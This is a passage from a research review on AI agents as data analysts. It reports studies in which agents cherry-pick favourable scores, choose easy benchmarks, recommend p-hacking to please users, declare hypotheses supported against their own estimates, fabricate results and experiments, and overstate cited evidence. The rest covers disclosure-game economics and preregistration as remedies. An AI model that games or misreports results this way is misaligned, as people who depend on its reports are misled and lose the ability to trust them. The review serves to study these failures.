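| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate, but it picked that candidate about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less. A careful researcher might also hesitate over a model that did well in validation and terribly on the test, because this can be a sign of a bug. But the right response would be to investigate, rather than just pick the candidate with the highest test score.

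Picking the best of several scores exaggerates performance more when the test is small. Suppose five equally good models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. On a test of 10,000 questions, chance moves each score by about half a percentage point, so the best of the five scores will be about half a point too high on average. On a test of 500 questions, it will be 2.4 points too high on average, and many machine-learning papers report improvements of that size.

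The same researchers found that one of the systems tended to choose easy tests. They asked each system to choose four of 20 benchmarks, which they had built at five levels of difficulty. When the list included the best previous scores, 47 per cent of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty, which is a poor way to choose but does not favour any particular result. The researchers also found no evidence that either system deliberately reported whichever metric made its results look better.

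### Examples that make agents agree

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows why running many agents and trusting their agreement can fail to make up for one agent's unreliable choices. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, ten years of trading records for a large American share fund. The agents answered six questions about how the market had changed, without being told what to find.

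When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6 per cent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of almost 5 per cent. Both answers were correct, because the share price roughly doubled over the period. The statistic used to measure market efficiency also varied by model, with every Opus agent using one and 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents using another. A user could therefore influence the result by choosing a model.

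Each agent then received written comments from two AI reviewers and revised its work. Many changed their methods, and 44 per cent changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the estimates moved in different directions, so on average they were as spread out as before.

In the last stage, every agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. Four of the five measured the effect of trading on prices the same way. The share of agents using that method rose from 56 to 99 per cent, and the range covering the middle half of the estimates shrank by 80 per cent. For the fund's quoted trading cost, on which the agents already largely agreed, the range shrank by 98 per cent.

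The agents seem to have copied the examples without considering whether the examples' methods were better. Two of the examples measured trading volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Seventy-eight of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The estimates stayed as far apart as before. On two other questions, the examples made the estimates more varied, because agents copied part of a method and combined it with different choices of their own.

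Gao and Xiao conclude that the later estimates were no more correct than the earlier ones, only more alike. A simple calculation shows how little such agreement may be worth. Suppose *n* agents each report the truth plus an error that comes from their choice of method, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then as informative as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

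independent ones. If the errors are unrelated, 150 agents count as 150. If copying raises the correlation to 0.9, they count as about 1.1. Agreement is good evidence only when the agents could easily have disagreed.

This also suggests that whoever picks the examples can strongly influence an agent's answer without stating a belief or a wish. Gao and Xiao did not test deliberately slanted examples, but they acknowledge that the AI reviewers that chose the top reports may have passed on their own preferences.

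### Newer models and ordinary use

Developers have released much stronger models since these experiments. Miao and colleagues repeated theirs with GPT-5.4 and showed that the result was not peculiar to Claude, but GPT-5.4 is no longer new either. Allen and Peterson found that newer models in their sample gave way to the user's wishes more. That is a reason for concern, but a trend across 14 models is weak evidence about the next generation, and training could make later models more resistant.

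More recent evidence comes from Meta, where staff use an agent to help with A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent recommended p-hacking in several sessions, for example by leaving out days with unfavourable results. The paper links this to sycophancy, since the people running the tests wanted positive results and the agent tried to help.

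Meta designed the agent so that it could not do calculations itself. It chooses which procedures to run, and conventional software produces every number in its reports. This guards against invented figures but does not stop the agent from recommending a misleading choice of days. When a product change has no effect, testing each week of a four-week experiment separately gives an 18.5 per cent chance that at least one week will show a significant difference. Checking every possible run of seven days raises the chance further, and the agent can make each new comparison in seconds.

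Daley and colleagues do not say how many sessions were affected or which model the agent used, so their account cannot show how common the problem is or whether it is less common in newer models. It does show that the behaviour occurs outside experiments, with users who have a real interest in the answer. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and tests extended because of their interim results.

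## Do AI agents draw conclusions their own results do not support?

Meta's agent cannot alter the numbers in its reports, but it still interprets them. The immigration experiment showed that human analysts have a lot of freedom at this step, since their conclusions were only loosely linked to their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the same survey data and hypothesis, and tested whether a prompt could change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates.

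### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

The agents were Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5. In each run, the agent first wrote a plan of up to 750 words without analysing anything. It then carried out the plan, saved its estimates in a table and judged whether the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy was supported, not supported or not testable. In its instructions, the agent was told that an earlier study had found no general effect and that it should not tune its results.

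Each agent did this 20 times with each of three prompts. The neutral prompt contained only the task. The belief prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and wanted tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt asked it to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis.

| Runs that concluded "support" | Neutral | Belief | Confirmatory |
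|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. On average, 18.7 per cent of the estimates in a run were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, with the neutral prompt, and 26.0 per cent were with the confirmatory prompt. The confidence intervals overlap, but this does not rule out a real change, and the rise is in the direction Claude Code was prompted to find. Even so, with the confirmatory prompt, about three-quarters of the estimates gave the hypothesis no significant support, while Claude Code declared it supported in nine in ten runs. Codex's share of significantly negative estimates hardly changed, from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent.

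Claude Code reworked its analyses. For example, the share of its models that used ordinary linear regression fell from 60 to 22 per cent, and it often dropped a control for the type of welfare state. But the new models gave much the same mix of results as the old ones. As Alizadeh and colleagues point out, someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the prompt had almost no effect.

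The researchers classified the verdicts by reading each conclusion. An automated text search of the neutral runs wrongly attributed 61 per cent of Claude Code's 1,058 estimates to runs that supported the hypothesis. Only two runs supported it, and no run produced more than 107 estimates, so those two can account for at most about a fifth of the total. Monitoring agents' verdicts with a simple text search is likely to produce similar mistakes.

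### What happened to the verdict rule?

A verdict rule specifies in advance which results will count as support. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 neutral plans included one, and six runs used a count, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of the six survey questions.

Suppose an agent finds two significant negative effects, three small negative ones and one small positive one. Under the four-of-six rule, it has to report that the data do not support the hypothesis. Without a rule, the agent has to decide how to interpret the results. It could use the same numbers to conclude that the data support the hypothesis, writing that five of the six effects point in the predicted direction, two of them significantly.

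With the confirmatory prompt, only eight of Claude Code's plans included an explicit rule, and only two runs used a count. The change was larger in the conclusions, where the number quoting a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as avoiding the rule rather than softening it.

They found softening in only three runs. In one, the agent accepted a *p*-value of 0.10. In another, it chose a loose count over the non-significant test in its own main specification. In the third, it decided after seeing its results that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction were enough. Those 18 estimates came from the same surveys and so shared much of the same chance error. With no real effect, at least 16 would point in the predicted direction less than once in a thousand times if the estimates were independent, but half the time if they shared all their chance error.

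The missing rules do not fully explain the change in verdicts. Subtracting the published counts gives the following breakdown for Claude Code.

| Claude Code's plan | Neutral: runs | Neutral: "support" | Confirmatory: runs | Confirmatory: "support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit rule | 9 | 2 | 12 | at least 10 |
| Explicit rule | 11 | 0 | 8 | 6 to 8 |

The confirmatory prompt raised the number of plans without a rule from nine to 12. At the neutral prompt's rates of two "support" verdicts per nine runs without a rule and none for runs with one, that change would have led to about three "support" verdicts in total. The actual total was 18, including at least six from the eight runs that had written a rule. Some of those rules may have been easy to satisfy, but most of the eight conclusions did not quote the rule. Leaving a rule out of the plan therefore mattered less than failing to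 apply one to the results.

Codex's runs also suggest that a missing rule is not enough to change the verdict. None of its neutral plans had an explicit rule, yet only three of those runs concluded "support". With the confirmatory prompt, 17 plans still had none, and five runs concluded "support". But the number of runs using an either-or rule rose from one to five. Such a rule gives the hypothesis two chances to pass, because it counts the hypothesis as supported if *either* the number of immigrants or the yearly flow has a significant negative effect.

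The prompt called for the most favourable results but not a favourable verdict, and the standard instruction not to tune the results still applied. Claude Code may simply have been obeying the prompt, but it could have presented its most favourable estimates and added that the full set did not support the hypothesis.

A related experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which part of a prompt caused an agent's behaviour. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked earlier versions of the same agents to reproduce published results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised this every time. In another condition, the agents also received the published paper and a prompt to choose results close to the published ones. Claude Code then recognised 70 per cent of the impossible tasks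 and Codex 60 per cent. For the rest, they invented results using numbers from the paper.

The team attributes this to the prompt. That is plausible for Codex, which still scored 90 per cent with the paper alone. But Claude Code scored only 63 per cent in that condition, so its drop seems to have come from seeing the expected answer. There were only ten such tasks, each run three times, so neither comparison is precise.

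### Why did a stated belief matter in one study and not another?

In the three-prompt study, telling an agent that it believed the hypothesis had no visible effect on its estimates. The average estimate across both agents went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, very slightly away from the stated belief. The verdicts moved towards the belief, but by no more than chance could explain. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, though. Claude Code's supporting runs rose from two to five, and a rough 95 per cent interval for that change goes from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

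Miao and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear gap between agents with opposite beliefs on the same immigration question. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Anti-immigration belief and no stated belief | Anti-immigration and pro-immigration beliefs |
| When agents chose their analyses | In a plan, before any results | Over ten rounds, after seeing earlier results |
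| How often the prompt stated the belief | Once, at the start | At the start and again in every round |
| What the researchers compared | The average of all estimates | The one estimate each agent chose |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |

Some of these differences would shrink the gap even if the agents behaved identically. Suppose the gap between agents with opposite beliefs is 0.002 in the first round and grows steadily to 0.010 in the tenth, and the estimates the agents finally choose are 0.020 apart. Averaging the estimates from all ten rounds would give a gap of 0.006. Comparing one side with neutral agents halfway between the two would halve that to 0.003. If the agents also had to choose their analyses before seeing any results, only the first-round gap would remain, and the difference from neutral agents would be 0.001. An experiment with 20 runs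 per group could easily miss a difference that small.

The same account would explain why Bertran and colleagues, who asked each agent for a single analysis, found only modest effects of belief. A belief seems to influence an agent most when it can react to its results and then report just one of them.

The choice of model is a less convincing explanation. The agents in the three-prompt study were newer and may have been harder to sway, but Miao and colleagues found a gap with models from both companies. The instructions may also have mattered, because Alizadeh and colleagues told every agent about the earlier null finding, which could have kept both groups close to it.

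Two changes to the three-prompt study would help answer the question. Asking each agent to name one main estimate would show how much selection adds, and letting it revise its plan after seeing results would show how much search adds.

Alizadeh and colleagues contrast their agents with the human teams in the original experiment. The third of teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third. But two teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, so the small difference in their average estimates did not appear in their conclusions. That difference also comes from an experiment that Borjas, Breznau and their critics are still arguing over.

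### Negative results can overreach too

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, without asking for a particular answer. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model usage, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers, knowing that an AI had written them. The study calls this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

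The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The lower-scoring paper was about a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to find a way to use signals from inside the model to detect when new data had made it less accurate. It tried several signals without success and concluded that such signals offered no advantage over methods that use only the model's predictions. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent had set up made the same objection, noting that six failed statistics did not show there was nothing to find.

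This is the same mistake as treating an inconclusive clinical trial as proof that two drugs are equally good. Weak experiments make it more likely. Suppose one of six approaches works, and a quick test has a 30 per cent chance of showing that it does. An agent that gives up on each approach after one failed test will discard the good one 70 per cent of the time. The agent in the study considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left.

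In the other paper, the agent investigated whether changes to a model's internal weights could control personality traits such as cheerfulness. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this measure might be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words even if its behaviour has not changed in any deeper way.

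Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but both agents dropped marketable claims that their experiments contradicted. The agent studying personality traits ran a comparison that gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. Both reviewers agreed that the papers adequately disclosed their limitations. Nguyen called the honesty of the paper he reviewed commendable, though he gave the paper the lowest possible score.

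A careful reader could therefore have seen why the conclusions were weak, so the agents failed mostly in judgement rather than disclosure. They repeatedly asked for AI reviews, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed better experiments. They were also somewhat selective about the reviews. Both agents noted in their final reports that the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts, although the other reviews were much harsher.

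Two papers are too few to show how often agents behave this way. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The task required a paper and did not let the agents admit defeat, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol also produced an honestly reported negative finding, so the result does not seem unique to Claude.

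In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Most of the improvement they claimed disappeared when the evaluators removed the effect of improper selection.

### Explaining a win that may be luck

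An agent can also report a real improvement and then invent a reason for it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published method and its code. A coding agent modifies the method until it beats the original, and a writing agent turns the results into a paper. The researchers then compared the papers with the code and results.

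When the new method did better in a table, the writing agent sometimes gave plausible explanations that had no basis in the experiments. It also described effects that the figures did not show. Even if the score in the table was correct, the explanation could persuade a reader that the method would work elsewhere.

Such explanations are risky because the system allows up to 50 rounds of modification in search of a version that beats the original. Suppose that 50 modified versions are all as good as the original, and that the 51 scores differ only by independent chance. Each version is equally likely to come first, so the original will win only one time in 51. The system would nearly always find a version that scored higher than the original, and the writing agent would then offer reasons for a difference that was due to chance.

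Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each baseline paper and ended up with one that worked, which suggests that many of the modified versions were worse than the original. But they accept that some of the successes may have been luck, because the system doesn't test why a change helps.

Automated review did not reliably favour the more accurate papers. For one of the three baseline methods, two papers scored higher than the one the researchers chose to release. When the researchers read these two, they found more invented numbers and unsupported claims.

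Some problems in these papers go beyond slant. The writing agent fabricated additional experiments, even though its instructions forbade this. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, only 21 of 135 papers by AI agents passed an integrity check, and the failures mostly involved mismatches between the paper and the work. Someone with the agent's files can find such errors by tracing each claim to its source, but this cannot test an explanation that no experiment addressed.

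The Jr. AI Scientist's coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Newer models are much more capable, but they can still struggle to judge what their results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which used a newer model, the agents' AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviews mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents' reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's review of its own conclusions.

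### Overstating other people's evidence

Many agents write reports based on published sources instead of new experiments. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines whether these reports make mixed evidence sound more conclusive than it is. The paper calls this *smoothing*. A smoothed claim has some support in the sources but is stronger or broader than the sources as a whole justify.

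To measure smoothing, the study used language models to extract the main conclusions from each report. One model searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, while another looked for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. A third model compared each conclusion with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially misleading.

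All seven systems produced many such claims. On the largest set of questions, 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims scored 3 or more, compared with just over half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's. Severe cases, scoring 4 or 5, were much rarer for most systems. They made up 2 per cent of Sol's claims and 4 per cent of Opus's, but 35 per cent of Gemini's.

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed three recurring patterns:

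- **Combining separate findings.** One report claimed that three techniques together would keep a very large model fast. Each had reduced costs in some settings, but the evidence did not test them together.
- **Widening the scope.** Another report described a family of image models as needing far less computing power, although this held only in particular comparisons.
- **Declaring a question closed.** A third said that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the sources showed it only reduces.

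Some questions seemed to encourage agents to leave out qualifications. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the agent may pick one and omit the caveats that would weaken the case for it. The user has not stated a preference, but the question presupposes that one approach is better.

The exact percentages depend on a model judge that is strict and imperfect. Of the claims that the judge flagged, only 62 per cent also received a score of 3 or more from a human annotator. If the same were true of Claude Sonnet 5's claims, the share with material smoothing would fall from about 60 per cent to 37 per cent, before adding any that the judge had missed. The two human annotators gave identical scores to only 58 per cent of claims, so people do not fully agree on the standard either.

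One likely cause is that the agents rarely opened the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest they relied on search results, which often leave out the qualifications in the full text. The researchers therefore tried giving the agents the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

| What the agent received | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
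|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Both changes together cut the share by more than half. These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute percentages, because the same judge scored every version. The instructions alone made little difference to Luna, presumably because an agent cannot report a qualification it has never read.

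The improved reports often kept the main point but made it less absolute. One question was how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The original report said that protection for important parts of the model should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of its sources showed that freezing those parts can work. With the documents and instructions, the agent still recommended protecting them, but listed freezing as one option.

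## What should a reader infer from a report by an analyst with its own aims?

Suppose an agent reports that method B beat method A on a significance test. How much this should change a reader's mind depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if B really is better divided by its probability if B is not. For a single test fixed in advance, this is the test's *power* (its chance of giving a significant result when the effect is real) divided by its false-positive rate. With a power of 80 per cent and a threshold of 5 per cent, the ratio is 0.80/0.05, so a significant result is 16 times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not.

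Now suppose the agent could run *k* independent analyses, each with the same power and threshold, and would report any success. It has a success to report unless all *k* fail, so the ratio becomes

(1 − 0.2^k) / (1 − 0.95^k).

The reader updates a belief by multiplying the starting odds by this ratio. The table assumes that the reader initially gave B a 20 per cent chance of being better, which is odds of 1 to 4.

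| Analyses available, *k* | Ratio if independent | Chance that B is better | Ratio if each pair has a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 16 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 38% | 5.7 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 21% | 3.5 |

With 50 independent analyses, the agent would nearly always find a success whether or not B was better, so the reader can infer almost nothing from its report.

The calculation assumes that the 5 per cent counts only false positives in B's favour, and that the reader learns only that some analysis was significant. A very small *p*-value would still be some evidence of a real effect, because with 50 tests and no real effect, the chance of any *p*-value below 0.0001 is at most 0.5 per cent. Correlation between the analyses also helps the reader, as the last column of the table shows, but the reader would need to know the correlation as well as *k*.

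The reader would learn far more from all ten results. Each independent success multiplies the odds of B by 16, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. One success in ten is therefore evidence against B, by about 77,000 to 1, while eight successes favour B by about 190 million to 1. An agent that reports only "a significant result" could have obtained either set of results, so its report favours B by only 2.5 to 1.

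### When silence gives the bad news away

An argument from economics implies that such an agent should not be able to hide its failures. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but can be as vague as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them.

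The same reasoning applies to the translation benchmark. Suppose that B's change in score was equally likely to be +6, +2, −2 or −6, and that the reader knows the agent has run the test. An agent with a gain reports it, so a reader who sees no score expects an average loss of four points. An agent with a two-point loss therefore reports it too, because the reader would otherwise assume a larger one. Only an agent with a six-point loss has no reason to report, so the reader can infer that loss from a missing score.

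The argument depends on the reader knowing the score exists. Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his proof assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying the case where nobody can verify how many data items the salesman has, but does not pursue it.

### Five tests or six?

Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Jiang (2019) explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that in Dye's model, a sender may have no evidence, and a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

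Suppose the reader sees five benchmark scores and thinks there is an even chance that the agent also ran translation. If it didn't, the reader's best guess for the change is zero. Agents that lost two or six points can now stay silent and pass for agents that never ran the test. Each of the two losses has a probability of one in eight, so a reader who understands all this will estimate the missing change as

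(0.5 × 0 + 0.125 × (−2) + 0.125 × (−6)) / 0.75 ≈ −1.3.

Agents with two-point and six-point losses both prefer to stay silent, because the reader then assumes a loss of only 1.3 points. An honest agent that never ran the test also loses 1.3 points of credit, though it has no result to disclose. If the reader is 90 per cent sure that the agent ran the test, agents with two-point losses disclose them, and silence counts as a loss of about 4.2 points. More suspicion leads to more disclosure, but it also does more harm to honest agents with nothing to disclose.

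A report that includes some bad results may still be incomplete. Jiang studies a new hedge fund whose investors don't know when it began trading, so the manager can drop early losses by claiming a later start. A very short record would look suspicious, so the manager may leave in some early losses that investors then ignore. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that senders with large datasets select data whose distribution matches what a better state of the world would have produced. An agent that follows this strategy would report a believable mix of good and bad results rather than only good ones.

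What a reader should infer depends on how uncertain they are about the number of hidden analyses. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run others in private. If the reader knows that the sender can run at most three more, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running three uninformative ones and publishing them all. If the reader does not know the maximum, the sender cannot prove this and may lose credibility, provided that a hidden experiment could have improved the reader's opinion.

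Even a reader who knows what evidence exists may not get all of it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines readers with only a few possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting a policy. Suppose a method's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a company adopts it if the expected quality is at least 60. Every agent whose method scores 20 or more can report just "at least 20". Their methods' average quality is 60, so the company adopts them all, and an agent whose method scores 95 gains nothing by being more precise. Limited attention can also keep evidence from the reader. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items.

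### Fixing the rule before the data

If readers cannot find out afterwards what an analyst had, they can ask for a commitment beforehand. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, work out when this helps. Their model has an analyst, such as a drug company, and a reader who must make a decision, such as a regulator. The analyst always wants a yes, and the game has four steps:

1. The reader announces a rule that fixes which decision will follow from any plan and report.
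2. The analyst, who may know things that the reader does not, sends a plan.
3. The analyst sees the data and chooses which results to report. It can hide results but cannot falsify them.
4. The reader applies the rule.

The analyst has what Kasy and Spiess call plausible deniability. If an experiment is missing from the report, the reader cannot tell whether the analyst hid it or it never took place.

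In their simplest example, the analyst hopes to run the same experiment at two sites. It succeeds with probability 0.9 at the first and 0.5 at the second. Each site gives an independent, normally distributed estimate of the effect. The table shows the results of applying four possible rules to this example, with a one-sided 5 per cent test.

| The reader's rule | Says yes when there is no effect | Says yes when the effect is two standard errors |
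|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Require the first site and ignore the second | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the analyst name its sites before seeing data, then require all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

The first rule breaks the 5 per cent limit because the analyst can report whichever site, or combination of sites, looks best. The second and third rules stay within the limit but miss many real effects. Naming the sites in advance keeps false positives below 5 per cent and catches almost as many real effects as trusting the analyst would.

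The contrast is starker with ten experiments, each available with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Kasy and Spiess find that a reader who takes reports at face value then accepts a non-existent effect almost half the time. A reader who insists on seeing all ten does little better, because the analyst has all ten only about 2 per cent of the time.

A plan lets the reader use what the analyst knows. The analyst may know which site will work or which outcome a drug is likely to affect. Before seeing the data, it cannot fit its claim to the results, so its best strategy is to name the outcome it expects to succeed. Once it has seen the results, it can claim that it always considered the successful outcome the important one, and the reader has no reason to believe this. Kasy and Spiess prove that without a message sent before the analyst sees the data, the reader's decision cannot draw on any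 of the analyst's private expertise.

For hypothesis tests, the best rule lets the analyst choose any test that would keep to the 5 per cent limit if the analyst reported all the data. If a result that the test needs is missing, the reader assumes the worst value it could have had. Grossman's buyers treat a silent seller the same way, but here the approach works because the plan lists the evidence that the reader should expect.

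A reader who assumes the worst penalises analysts who have bad luck. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with an experiment on ways to motivate online workers, using experts' forecasts of the effects. When the analyst is sure that two chosen treatments will go ahead, the best plan has a 52 per cent chance of success on average, compared with 50 per cent for a simpler standard test. If one treatment has only a 50 per cent chance of going ahead and the other 70 per cent, the chance of success falls to 32 per cent for the best plan and 26 per cent for the standard test.

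An analyst who shares the reader's aims has no reason to mislead, so it needs no advance plan. This partly answers the objection that preregistration is pointless for honest researchers, because a plan is useful when the reader cannot be sure of the researcher's aims. The reader must also stick to the rule, because a regulator that makes exceptions for impressive but incomplete reports will teach companies to submit them. The model leaves out reviewers, reputations and the effort of writing complicated plans, and it assumes that the analyst has not seen the data when it sends the plan. Finding out whether plans restrain real researchers requires evidence.

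### Could readers discount every report?

Treating every report with suspicion protects a reader against believing too much, but the reader then doubts honest reports as much as slanted ones, because the two look the same.

Suppose that 1,000 analysts each run one planned test, while another 1,000 each search through 50 independent analyses. One idea in five is right.

| | Real effects reported | False positives reported | Share of reports that are right |
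|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 analysts who run one test | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,000 analysts who search through 50 | 200 | 738 | 21% |
| All reports together | 360 | 778 | 32% |

A reader who cannot tell the groups apart should give every report a 32 per cent chance of being right. If the reader acts only on findings that are more likely right than wrong, they will discard every report, including those of 160 real effects that honest analysts found by sound methods. Even if only one analyst in ten searches, the likelihood ratio for a typical report falls from 16 to about 6.

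If readers discount every report equally, honest analysts also have a reason to start searching through many tests. Readers trust them no more for running a single test, and searching would at least give them more to report. Grossman describes the same problem in markets where buyers cannot judge quality. All goods sell at one price, and sellers of poor goods prefer not to disclose their quality. Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, finds that senders with little data lose from readers' scepticism even though they disclose everything, while senders with large datasets can gain by dropping observations.

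The reader can also lose from selective reporting. Di Tillio and Ottaviani's *Persuasion bias in science* analyses a game between a researcher who wants a treatment accepted and an evaluator who weighs its cost. In the simple version of the game, selective reporting leaves the evaluator worse off if accepting the treatment is costly enough.

Suspicion can sometimes be useful. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* describes a biased researcher whose effort nobody can observe. To prove that it is hiding nothing, the researcher does more research than it otherwise would and discloses everything it finds. Society can benefit from the extra research, so a law that forced disclosure might do harm. But a reader can apply this reasoning only with some idea of how much research is in the researcher's interest, which is hard to judge when another analysis takes almost no effort.

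### Why cheap analyses make the count unknowable

A reader could once estimate a rough limit on *k* from the length of a project. If each analysis takes a week, a three-month project has time for about 13. One of Miao and colleagues' agents needed only 15 minutes. At that rate, a single agent working without a break could finish 8,640 analyses in 90 days, and its user could run many agents at once. Dai and colleagues' sender could prove its honesty only because the reader knew its maximum, and for AI agents that maximum has largely disappeared.

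An analyst also has many analyses to try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses experiments that use AI agents as subjects, where researchers choose the prompt wording, the model, its settings and how to score the answers. These choices easily produce thousands of defensible versions of an experiment, each of which takes seconds and costs pennies. Its example tests whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Depending on the version, the models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

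Even the agent may not know how many tests were run. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an AI assistant does not remember earlier conversations and keeps no record of earlier specifications unless the analyst sets one up. A user could ask for the same analysis in 50 separate conversations and keep the best report. Each agent could truthfully write that it had run one test, but the chosen report would still have been selected from *k* = 50 tests. Within a conversation, each new estimate is another chance to get a favourable result by luck, even though asking for a better model feels like progress towards the right answer.

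Testing a finding on new data can avoid the problem without anyone having to count the analyses tried. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, lets agents search for better ways to combine forecasts, then evaluates the results on data held back from the search. If an analyst tests one finding from such a search once on new data, *k* = 1 for that test, however long the search was. With 80 per cent power, a significant result again has a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1, provided that the analyst would have had to report a failure.

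When there are no new data, inexpensive AI agents can still help the reader. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses agents to rebuild the main estimate in each of 324 finance papers and then run a set of alternative analyses. To keep the agents from choosing analyses by their results, one agent fixes the alternatives before any agent estimates them, and no agent may read published criticism of the paper. The reader then knows how many alternatives the agents ran and how many agreed with the original claim, but not which analyses the paper's authors had tried.

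Miao and colleagues use a similar approach to measure how unusual a reported result is. Their agents generate many plausible analyses of the same data, and an *m-value* below 0.05 means that the reported result is among the most extreme 5 per cent. In the immigration experiment, 13.5 per cent of the human analyses fell in that range, compared with the 5 per cent expected if the teams had picked at random from the agents' analyses. This does not show that the teams were hunting for striking results. They had no reward for either answer, and some may have made choices that the agents seldom make.

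## What can be detected when the whole record of the work is open?

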